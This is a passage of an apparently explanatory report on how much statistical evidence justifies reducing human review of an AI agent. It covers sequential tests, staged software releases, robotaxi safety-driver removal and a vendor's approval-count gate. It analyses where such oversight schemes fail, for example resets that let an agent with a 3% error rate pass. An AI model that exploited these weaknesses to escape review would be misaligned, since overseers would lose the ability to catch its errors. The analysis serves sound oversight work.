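The five extra actions, from 142 to 147, turn an approximate limit into a guaranteed one. Wald's 18 also depends on the lower boundary, which ends the test for some bad agents before they can pass by chance. If a manager ignores that boundary and keeps testing, the risk at 18 rises to about 5.5%. At 20 it stays at or below 5% whether or not the company ever stops testing an agent that does badly. Little of the permitted risk goes unused, because a clean action raises the ratio by only 2%. The ratio is therefore between 20 and 20.4 when an agent passes, so an agent at 3%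 that stays under test indefinitely passes between 4.9% and 5% of the time.

If the retailer drops the lower boundary, every agent at 1% eventually passes, but the average wait rises from 274 actions to about 326 because agents with a poor start stay in the test. The retailer can instead keep the lower boundary as a signal to repair the agent, which can only reduce the risk of wrongful loosening.

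The 1% in the calculation is a guess at the agent's intervention rate, and the guarantee against 3% holds even if the guess is wrong. With a guess of 0.1%, a perfect record passes after 102 actions, but each intervention adds about 116 actions to the test instead of 55. A guess of zero gives the zero-failure plan, in which a perfect record passes after 99 actions, but a single intervention loses all the bettor's money and the agent can no longer pass. A company unsure which guess to use can split the starting money between them. With half on 0.1% and half on 1%, a perfect record passes after 115 actions.

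### P-values and limits that stay valid

Companies that run websites had the same problem with A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compare the results, because their staff watch the numbers as they arrive. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) keeps the familiar dashboard but changes the calculation behind it. Its always-valid p-value has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 5% when there is no real difference. For the retailer, one divided by the highest likelihood ratio so far is such a p-value. After 99 clean actions, the ordinary p-value is 4.9% and the always-valid one is 13%.

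A confidence sequence does the same for estimates. It gives an interval after each observation, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The analyst constructs it by running a separate e-process against each possible rate and discarding a rate once its e-process reaches 20. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an experimentation service that Adobe built on this method because its customers look at results while tests are still running.

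The width depends heavily on how the retailer spreads its bets. If it spreads them evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, a perfect record brings the upper limit below 3% only after 284 actions, when an ordinary limit would be 1.05%. This is because many of the bets are on implausible rates, such as an agent that errs half the time. If the retailer instead spreads the bets against each candidate rate only over lower rates, the limit falls below 3% after 148 clean actions, or 226 actions with one intervention. The figure of 148 is little more than the simple test requires for a perfect record. The retailer also gets a valid upper limit on the agent's rate at the moment it stops, which Wald's test does not supply.

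This freedom comes with lower power at any given sample size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated a trial of a reading app with a look after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. When the app had no effect, stopping at the first ordinary p-value below 5% gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials, compared with 2.2% for an e-process. When the app had a small effect, the e-process detected it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group and in 92% by 1,000. A test designed for exactly 200 per group would have detected it in 52%. The retailer's e-process loses less power because the company has specified in advance which two rates matter.

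*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a way to recover some power through randomization. An analyst who has to stop before the ratio reaches 20 may draw a random number and still reject the hypothesis with a probability that depends on the evidence. A retailer that ran out of time with a ratio of 10 could decide by coin toss whether to loosen review and still keep its 5% guarantee, though an auditor seems very unlikely to accept this.

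Ville's inequality holds no matter when the tester chooses to stop, but its guarantee can fail when errors are correlated. The proof requires each action to have at least a 3% chance of being wrong given everything that came before, and an average of 3% is not enough. The agent in the earlier example, which gets all five actions wrong for 3% of its customers, fails this condition because once the first action in a conversation is right, the next four are certain to be. It has a 40% chance of completing 147 actions without an error, because they cover only 30 conversations. The retailer could restore the guarantee by betting on whole conversations. Recent proposals for giving AI agents more freedom include e-processes, which depend on the same condition.

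### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Some statisticians deny that the plan for when to stop collecting data should affect what the data mean. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same name, Anscombe (1963) argued that error rates are the wrong tool for interpreting an experiment and that analysts should follow the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the evidence in the data lies in how probable each hypothesis makes those data.

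If an agent's true intervention rate is *p*, the probability of seeing a particular record of *k* interventions in *n* actions and then stopping is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, multiplied by the chance that the manager would stop after seeing that record. The manager does not know *p*, so the second factor is the same for every *p* and cancels when we compare two rates. One intervention in 157 actions is 8 times as probable from an agent at 1% as from one at 3%, whether the manager planned 157 actions or stopped on a whim. A Bayesian who began with even odds between the two rates now gives 89% to the lower one in both cases, and sees no reason for the manager's plan to change that conclusion.

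The reply is that the retailer has promised to limit how often its procedure lets a bad agent through. That frequency does depend on when the manager stops, as the first table shows.

Bayesian stopping rules offer a different guarantee. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), by the Microsoft researchers Deng, Lu and Chen, proved that Bayesian testing remains valid under continuous monitoring with proper stopping rules. According to *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), if an analyst rejects a hypothesis only once the odds against it exceed *K*, at most 1/(*K* + 1) of the rejections will be mistakes. With *K* at 19, at most 5% of the agents the company promotes will be bad, whereas the retailer's 5% is a share of the bad agents it tests.

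The gap between these promises can be large. Suppose that nine in ten of the retailer's agents are at 1%, the rest are at 3%, and the manager knows this, so that 37 clean actions are enough, as before. If testing continues until an agent passes, about 47% of the bad agents eventually do, but they are so rare that they make up only about 5% of those promoted, as the Bayesian promised. If half of the agents are bad and the manager still assumes one in ten, about 32% of those promoted will be bad. The Bayesian guarantee depends on an accurate prior, and a company with a handful of agents has little evidence for one.

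Patra and Jha point out that, in more complicated models, some widely used default priors fail to keep error rates low when analysts stop as soon as the evidence looks good.

The ordinary 95% limit satisfies neither camp because, as Lindley showed in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957), a result can be significant at the 5% level while the hypothesis it rejects remains 95% probable. Similarly, the manager's standard weakens as the record grows. After 99 clean actions, the likelihood ratio in favour of 1% over 3% is 7.5. At the eighth opportunity, with 7 interventions in 436 actions, it is 2.9. With 12 interventions in 650 actions, the limit is still below 3%, but the record is slightly more probable from an agent at 3% than from one at 1%, and fits an agent near 1.8% better than either.

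A threshold of 20 on the likelihood ratio limits the error rate no matter when testing stops, and a Bayesian can multiply the same ratio by whatever prior odds seem right, so the retailer doesn't need to settle the dispute.

### Changing the rules, restarting and testing many agents

A manager can also gain extra chances without looking too often, for example by changing the standard after seeing the data. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that an error rate is inflated only if it exceeds the level set for the inference actually made. On that view, a company that openly chooses a 10% risk beforehand, which requires 76 clean actions, is running a lenient but honest test. A company cannot use that defence if it announces 5%, reaches action 80 without an intervention and then decides that 10% is enough.

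Reclassifying an error is harder to notice and does more damage. Suppose the manager follows the 99-action plan but, if there has been exactly one intervention, always finds a reason not to count it, such as the reviewer being fussy about tone. An agent with a 3% intervention rate then has a 20% chance of passing (at most one intervention) instead of 4.9% (no interventions). Reviewers should decide what counts as an intervention before the test, and someone who doesn't know how close the agent is to passing should settle disputed cases.

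Restarting the count after a bad week also gives the agent extra attempts. If the manager restarts after every intervention, an agent at 3% is certain to pass eventually, as it is under Dodge's factory plan. A retailer that wants the option of restarting can assign half of its 5% risk to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The total risk then never exceeds 5%, however many times the manager restarts. Under this split, the likelihood ratio must reach 40 on the first attempt and 80 on the second, which takes 181 and 215 clean actions respectively.

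Testing many agents or action types also multiplies the chances of error. If the retailer tests 20 types of action separately and all of them are at 3%, it will wrongly loosen one of them on average. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful loosening is 64%. Shaffer's *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* traces the problem to the French mathematician Cournot, who pointed out in 1843 that an investigator can divide a population by an unlimited number of features. A manager who splits the record by request type, language and time of day will eventually find a group in which the agent looks excellent.

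Whether to correct for this depends on the decision. If each action type has its own owner, safeguards and permitted risk, the retailer may accept 5% for each. If the manager picks the type with the best results out of 20 and presents it as proof that the agent is ready, the test must account for that selection. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 20. Each type then needs a likelihood ratio of 400, or 294 clean actions, exactly twice as many actions as without the correction.

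A milder method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the types whose review the retailer loosens. The version for e-processes, e-BH, lets the retailer loosen review for *k* of its 20 types if each of those *k* has a ratio of at least 20/(0.05 × *k*).

| Types that pass together | Ratio each one needs | Clean actions for each type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 294 |
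| 10 | 40 | 181 |
| 20 | 20 | 147 |

The correction makes good types almost no harder to identify when nearly all types are good, but much harder when few are. In Patra and Jha's simulation of 20 outcomes with three real effects, e-BH found an average of no more than 0.62 real effects, compared with 1.54 for the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The standard procedure relies on the tests being independent or positively related, whereas e-BH works under any dependence between them. The outcomes in Patra and Jha's simulation were independent, so e-BH's protection against dependence had no value there. The retailer's 20 action types run on the same model, and one misunderstanding of policy can affect several at once. The retailer therefore has more reason to use the stricter method, at least until it knows how its errors are related.

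## Staged release of software and the removal of safety drivers, 2010 to 2026

A bad agent sometimes passes even a well-designed test, and the damage it does then depends on how much work it is given. During the 2010s, internet companies that changed their software many times a day limited the damage from faulty versions by releasing each new version to a few users first. In the same years, companies developing self-driving cars began removing human supervisors from their vehicles, one city and one type of road at a time. Both groups split a large decision into stages so that they could use the record from one stage when deciding on the next.

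### How a staged release works

In a canary release, a company gives a new version of its software to a small random share of users and compares them with a similar group on the old version. If the new version does worse, the company returns everyone to the old one, which is called a rollback. Otherwise, it increases the share and compares again.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system built at Uber and gives this example schedule.

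| Day | Users on the new version | Comparison group on the old version | Other users, also on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and a new model from its supplier raises the true error rate from 1% to 3%. If the retailer gave the new model to every customer at once, the agent would make 200 extra errors a day. Under Uber's schedule, it would make 2 extra errors on the first day, 10 on the second and 40 on the third. The first day's data would typically show three errors from the new model and one from the old, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end of the third day, the retailer could expect about 78 errors from the new model and 26 from the old one over equal numbers of actions. Rolling back then would limit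 the total to 52 extra errors, compared with 600 over three days of full release.

The company also needs a rule for when to enlarge the share, and Zhao and colleagues compare three. The company can enlarge it after a set period (a time-based rule), once there are enough data to detect a decline of a chosen size (a power-based rule), or based on a Bayesian estimate of the possible harm (a risk-based rule). The time-based rule is the easiest to explain, but a day without reported problems may only mean that hardly anyone used the feature.

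Under all three rules, the new version advances unless the data show a problem, the opposite of the retailer's presumption. This default is reasonable if most changes are harmless and the company can reverse them in seconds, but it is a poor model for giving an agent new authority.

### Sequential tests for releases

For years, Netflix analyzed its canary tests with statistical methods designed for a single look at the data. Developers applied them repeatedly, hoping to catch faults early, and this caused too many false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the anytime-valid methods that replaced them.

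One of Netflix's main measures is the delay between a user pressing play and the video starting. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged while making a few users, who may already have slow connections, wait much longer. The test therefore estimates the whole distribution of delays for each version, with a confidence band around each estimate that is wide enough to hold at every moment of the test. It raises an alarm as soon as the two bands separate at any point. To monitor errors, which are events rather than measurements, it applies the same method to the time between them.

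In one case, a new version increased the delay, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that the earlier fixed-length tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix chose to describe these two successes, so they show how quickly the test can work but not how often it misses a fault.

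Approving a version takes much longer than catching a bad one. A developer can set a tolerance and stop the test once the bands show that any difference between the versions is smaller. For a tolerance of two percentage points and a 1% error rate, the formula gives a maximum of about 370,000 observations per group. Netflix can collect that many quickly, but an agent with 10,000 actions a day, split evenly between two versions, would need up to about 74 days. Two percentage points is also the gap between the retailer's acceptable and unacceptable rates. A test designed for yes-or-no outcomes would need far less data, but showing that a version is safe would still take longer than detecting a very bad one.

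Uber's monitoring uses a variant of Wald's test that averages the likelihood ratio over many possible effect sizes. Zhao and colleagues tried it on a week of real data, giving two groups of users the same version and testing every hour. The test raised too many false alarms because it assumed that observations were independent, when one user generates many related observations. They corrected this by randomly dividing users into ten or more subsets and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each subset in turn. This kept the false alarm rate below 5% with little loss of power. The retailer could divide its customers in the same way, since errors also cluster by customer.

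Companies can also shorten a test by adjusting for differences they can predict. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses such an adjustment to reach a decision sooner in a canary test at a streaming company. A retailer might adjust for the type of request, since refunds probably go wrong more often than address changes.

### Limiting exposure and limiting review

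A canary release limits exposure, the number of people a fault can reach, while a rule for loosening review limits the share of the agent's work that nobody checks. Both limits may apply to the same agent, and the retailer should set them separately. For example, it could let a new agent serve every customer with full review, or serve 1% of customers with none.

If reviewers catch every error, releasing an agent to more customers while reviewing every action lets no errors through and produces evidence faster, but takes more staff time. Reviewing only some actions lets errors through. If an agent makes errors in 3% of its 10,000 daily actions, checking one action in ten for all customers would let through about 270 errors a day.

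The retailer can combine the methods by reducing review in stages. It might have reviewers check one in ten actions in a random 5% of conversations and every action in the rest. Reviewers would miss about 13 or 14 errors a day and still check more than 95% of all actions. The retailer could then compare complaints and reversed refunds in the two groups.

A company that loosens review of an AI agent needs independent measures of its errors because reviewers are part of how the company detects them. Netflix's software records a failed video whether or not anyone is watching the test, but if an agent issues a wrong refund and no reviewer checks it, there may be no record of the error. Rollback is also harder, since a company can switch off a software feature in seconds but can restore full review only if it still has enough reviewers.

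### How many miles prove a car safe

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car and takes over when necessary, so removing the driver reduces human review. The removal usually happens all at once for a given vehicle, and an error can kill somebody. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that removing the driver was safe.

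Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car has that rate and its miles are independent, the zero-failure formula gives the distance it must cover without a death for 95% confidence that its rate is lower:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. At the time, no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock also considered harder tasks, such as measuring the fatality rate precisely or showing a modest improvement on human drivers, and some of these required hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

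Like the retailer's zero-failure plan, such a test would reject many good cars. The calculation also assumes that the car and its driving conditions stay the same over the whole distance, but developers constantly revise the software.

Less serious events are more common, so they take fewer miles to measure. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes estimates of how often human drivers crash on surface streets where it operates. These estimates give the following distances.

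| Event | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death, at the national rate | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Developers can learn something useful from the rate of minor crashes long before they reach 275 million miles. But a low rate of minor crashes does not prove a low rate of deaths, since the two may have different causes.

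### What disengagement reports counted

While safety drivers were still in the cars, companies could count a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the driver to take over at once. California required companies testing on its public roads to report their disengagements and autonomous miles each year. The number of disengagements per mile is a measure very similar to the retailer's intervention rate.

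Journalists used the figures to rank companies, but the figures could not support a ranking, partly because the companies drove on different roads. In this invented example, company B is twice as good as company A on both types of road.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements per 1,000 freeway miles | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 city-centre miles | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Share of miles driven in city centres | 10% | 90% |
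| Overall disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Company B's overall rate is more than twice as high because it does most of its testing where driving is difficult. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Uber keeps its two groups the same size at each stage to avoid it.

Companies also had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A cautious company that told its drivers to intervene at the first doubt could report more disengagements than a reckless one with the same software. A company could improve its rate by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. Some companies drove so few miles that their rates meant almost nothing. A company with no disengagements in 20,000 miles would rank first, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate would be about one per 6,700 miles.

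The figures were more useful for tracking changes within one company, if its routes and instructions stayed the same. Even then, an apparent improvement could be too uneven to distinguish from no change, as the analysis of Waymo's records from 2017 to 2019 found. Intervention rates could similarly mislead the retailer when it compares two suppliers' agents, unless the same reviewers apply the same rules to the same mix of requests.

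### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's result applies when mileage is the only evidence. Lorenzo Strigini defends it on those terms in a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Developers usually know more, from design analysis, simulation and earlier systems. Bayesian analysts can include this knowledge in a prior, but they must normally assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that even standard priors meant to express ignorance can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions when failures are rare or absent.

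Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites a proof by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that, for a belief of this kind, the worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates.

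Suppose the retailer's engineers have examined the agent's permissions and are 90% confident that it has no fault that could make it delete the wrong account. They say nothing about how often it would do so if they are wrong. Write θ for their confidence and *x* for the unknown failure rate of a faulty agent. After *n* actions without a wrong deletion, the chance that the next *t* actions are also free of one is

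P = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ].

The engineers then choose the *x* that makes *P* as small as possible. This worst case is an intermediate value, because an agent with a very low *x* would probably survive the next stage too, and one with a high *x* would almost certainly have failed already. For θ = 90% and *t* = *n*, the worst-case fault had about a 49% chance of staying hidden so far, which gives a *P* of 97.4%.

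The next table gives the lowest possible chance that the next stage has no failures. This chance depends only on the ratio of *t* to *n*, so the table applies equally to 1,000 actions and to 1 million.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Next stage a tenth as long as the record | Equally long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 70% | 98.7% | 91.1% | 77.0% |
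| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |

Peter Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied this reasoning to the staged deployment of self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their proposal, confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer first limits operation to a short period or a small fleet. Each safe stage raises the lower bound on the chance of safe operation in the near future, which can justify a longer stage or a larger fleet.

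If the engineers began 90% confident that the agent had no fault, the retailer could follow 10,000 clean actions with stages of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, and have at least a 97.4% chance of success at the start of each stage. If it kept every stage at 10,000 actions, that chance would rise to 99.6% once the record reached 100,000. Because an agent with no fault never fails, the engineers' initial confidence implies at most a 10% chance that the agent ever deletes a wrong account, however many stages follow.

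The method establishes much less than Kalra and Paddock's test. It estimates the chance of getting safely through the next stage, but not the long-run failure rate. It also depends heavily on the initial 90%, which did not come from a clean record. A single wrong deletion would refute the belief that the agent has no such fault, and the engineers would have to repair the agent and argue their case again.

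Evidence from one stage of a release counts for less when the next stage takes place in a new context. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a developer who starts with 80% confidence and has some reason to think the second context is no harder than the first. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the second context alone, conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the first context raises it to only about 89.9%, and more scenarios from the first context add almost nothing. Similarly, a retailer that moved its agent from address changes to refunds could count some of the agent's earlier record, but would still need experience with refunds.

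Correlated errors are a problem for this method too. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that if the assessor doubts that tests are independent, a longer clean record can eventually lower conservative confidence, because a very long clean run begins to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows an exception for systems simple enough to be free of faults. In its example, an assessor starts with 70% confidence that a nuclear safety system has no faults. Failure-free tests then never reduce confidence, though they raise it only to a limit below certainty. An agent built on a language model is very unlikely to be free of all faults, so the exception is more useful for the permission checks around it.

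### How Waymo and Tesla removed the driver

No robotaxi company drove 275 million miles with a safety driver before removing the driver. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in 15 American cities. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), it enters a new city by running closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads.

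Waymo describes its published crash rates as retrospective validation. They cover only miles driven after the safety driver was removed, so they could not have justified the original decision to remove the driver. Waymo judges readiness by a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

Waymo's cars had nevertheless driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, a fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months, but Waymo's fleet could drive that much only because it was already in commercial service.

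Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with any injury. The first figure corresponds to about 3 crashes, against an expected 58. The chi-square formula for a fixed-length test gives a 95% upper limit of 0.029 such crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

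Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, adjusting the human rates for where its cars drive and for injuries that people never report to the police. It publishes the crash identifiers so that others can check its counts, but it carries out the comparison itself, and the human rates exclude freeways. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also use only roads mapped in advance. The mileage pools many versions of the software, and the published category combines deaths with serious injuries, so the comparison does not test the fatality rate separately.

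Tesla has removed its safety monitors faster and published less. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* describes the early stages. The service began in Austin in June 2025, open only to selected customers and with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Tesla tested cars without a monitor in December 2025 and began carrying passengers in a few such cars in January 2026, while the rest of the fleet kept its monitors.

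Tesla may have moved some supervision outside its robotaxis rather than ended it. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes claims, which Tesla had not confirmed, that monitors were following in other cars. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reports that the company used such chase cars at first and later allowed occasional remote control instead. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

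In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", but it does not define "notable". Dow counters that government documents had recorded at least 17 incidents by May, though some of those may have happened with a monitor in the car. Even if there were no injury crashes in those 380,000 miles, the upper limit on the rate would be about 7.9 per million miles, roughly twice the human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's data. By early September the total had reached 1 million miles. If none of those miles included an injury crash, the limit would be 3.0, which is below the human rate, but there would still be very little evidence about serious injuries.

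Regulators also set minimum test distances. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that, under rules the state adopted in April 2026, light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before driverless testing and another 50,000 before the next phase. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles each time. The distances cannot demonstrate safety by themselves, since even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the same rules tighten the requirements for safety cases, reporting and enforcement.

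### The return of the driver on freeways

Regulators can also withdraw permission to operate without a safety driver. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its driverless permits in California in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

Waymo's reversal in 2026 was narrower. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025 and paused it in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, resumed the service in July and expanded it in August. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor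 Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which in effect restores full review for one type of road. Service on surface streets continues. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that it has corrected the cause. Suppliers faced a similar requirement under the later editions of the American military's inspection standards. Waymo's experience in July shows that a pause and a repair may not be enough without evidence that the repair works.

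None of these freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in Waymo's crash rates. They were also rare for the amount of driving. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a recall filing with eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California alone in September. At that pace, there was fewer than one incident per 180,000 rides. But most rides don't involve a closed freeway lane, and the chance of failure when a car encounters one must be far higher. People were working behind those barriers, so the DMV had good reason to act before a crash.

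### What transfers to software agents

The freeway ban suggests that a retailer should grant and withdraw autonomy separately for each kind of work. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not show that Waymo's cars could handle a freeway construction zone. Similarly, California's trucking rules allow some miles from other states to count only if the driving conditions there are comparable and equivalent safety data support them. The retailer could set the same conditions for a supplier that offers another customer's record as evidence.

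The DMV acted on closed-lane incidents that hurt nobody, and the retailer should likewise count an unauthorised refund as a failure even when it does no harm.

Driving has a human benchmark and easily detected failures, which most office work lacks. The driving benchmark comes from decades of police records, but few retailers know how often their own staff issue a wrong refund. They could find out by having the agent's reviewers check some human work too. Crashes are usually noticed, and American regulators require robotaxi companies to report them, so Waymo could keep counting its failures after it removed the safety drivers. A customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to complain, so the retailer has to keep checking a random sample for as long as it uses the agent, however good the agent's record becomes.

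The retailer's position is easier in other respects. It can randomly assign customers to two levels of review, whereas a company choosing where its cars may drive can't make such a simple comparison. The retailer can also hold an unusual refund for an hour until a person looks at it. A car approaching a construction zone at freeway speed has to act within seconds, so a human who is no longer at the wheel may be of little help.

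## Rules for giving AI agents more freedom, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, rules began to appear on how much evidence an AI agent needs before people stop checking its work. One comes from a company that sells a program for applying it, one from the Utah government, and one from two researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

### A separate count for each kind of action

Taneja and Weber, who showed that ten clean approvals prove little, work for Pheo, which sells a gate for coding agents. The gate checks each command an agent is about to run and allows it, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. It keeps a separate count for each class of action on each resource, such as a code repository, and there are 33 classes. An approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches a set number, the agent may take that class of action on that resource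 unattended. For example, an agent could write documentation unattended while a person still approved every change to business logic.

The operator chooses a tolerable failure rate ε for each class. The zero-failure formula from hardware testing then gives *N*, the number of clean approvals in a row needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than ε.

| Class of action | Tolerable failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Average actions reviewed to get there |
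|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, writing documentation and tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands, boilerplate code | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, software dependencies, merges | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Illustration of a stricter tolerance | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |
| 13 classes, including deployments, destructive commands and access to credentials | None | Never qualifies | – |

The last row applies regardless of the agent's record, because a clean record doesn't make an action recoverable. Pheo's program already enforces this row, but the tolerances in the rows above it are only proposed. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that the program still requires ten clean approvals by default for the other 20 classes.

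### The cost of resetting the count

The last column of the table is much larger than the one before it because a single rejection resets the count to zero. The average number of actions needed to get N clean ones in a row is (1 − qᴺ) / ((1 − q) qᴺ), where *q* = 1 − ε is the chance of a clean action. The same formula gives the average length of full review in Dodge's factory plan.

Taneja and Weber present these averages as the true number of actions their rule requires, but they calculate them for an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerance. A more reliable agent needs far fewer. At a true failure rate of 1%, an agent reaches 59 clean approvals in a row after about 81 actions on average, compared with 392 at 5%.

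The figure of 392 is also the average number of reviews before an agent that fails 5% of the time runs unattended. The formula for *N* limits the chance of passing to 5% for one attempt, but the reset lets the agent keep trying, so it is certain to pass eventually. Dodge could accept this because his inspectors kept sampling and went back to full inspection when they found a defect. Taneja and Weber's count changes only when a person approves or rejects something, so it cannot return an unattended agent to review.

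They mention a gentler alternative, a Bayesian estimate that counts a rejection but keeps the earlier record. If the retailer started by treating every failure rate as equally likely and loosened review once there was a 95% probability that the rate was below 3%, its agent would pass after 98 actions with no interventions or 156 with one. Each threshold is one action lower than that of the manager who watched an ordinary confidence limit on a dashboard. The next table compares both rules with the e-process over the 436 actions of the retailer's fixed-size test.

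| Rule | Actions needed with a perfect record | Chance that an agent at 1% passes by action 436 | Chance that an agent at 3% passes by action 436 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 clean actions in a row, resetting after each intervention | 99 | 98% | 47% |
| Running Bayesian estimate | 98 | 95% | about 14% |
| E-process with a threshold of 20 | 147 | 81% | 4% |

The reset lets through nearly half of the bad agents, though it looks like the strictest of these rules to someone whose count has just gone back to zero. Taneja and Weber prefer it partly because an auditor can check it by counting. An auditor could also check the e-process by counting, since its thresholds fit in a short table.

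### Risk per action and risk over a period

A tolerance of 0.5% applies to each action, so mistakes accumulate over a long run. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with that error rate, left alone for 1,000 actions, will make five mistakes on average and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one. They advise operators with a quarterly failure budget to calculate *N* from it.

Suppose the retailer will accept a 10% chance that its agent wrongly closes any account during the next 1,000 unattended actions. The failure rate must then be at most about 0.0105%, and ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence takes about 28,400 actions with no wrongful closures. The ratio stays the same for longer periods, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 is about 28.4. To meet this target only by counting error-free actions, a company needs an error-free record about 28 times as long as the period for which it wants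 to leave the agent unattended.

Separate counts also increase the risk of wrongful promotion. If an operator keeps 100 counts, each with a 5% chance of error, and every agent is exactly at its tolerance, the operator should expect about five wrongful promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. These figures assume one attempt per count, and the reset raises both by allowing more attempts.

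### Commands that the gate misreads

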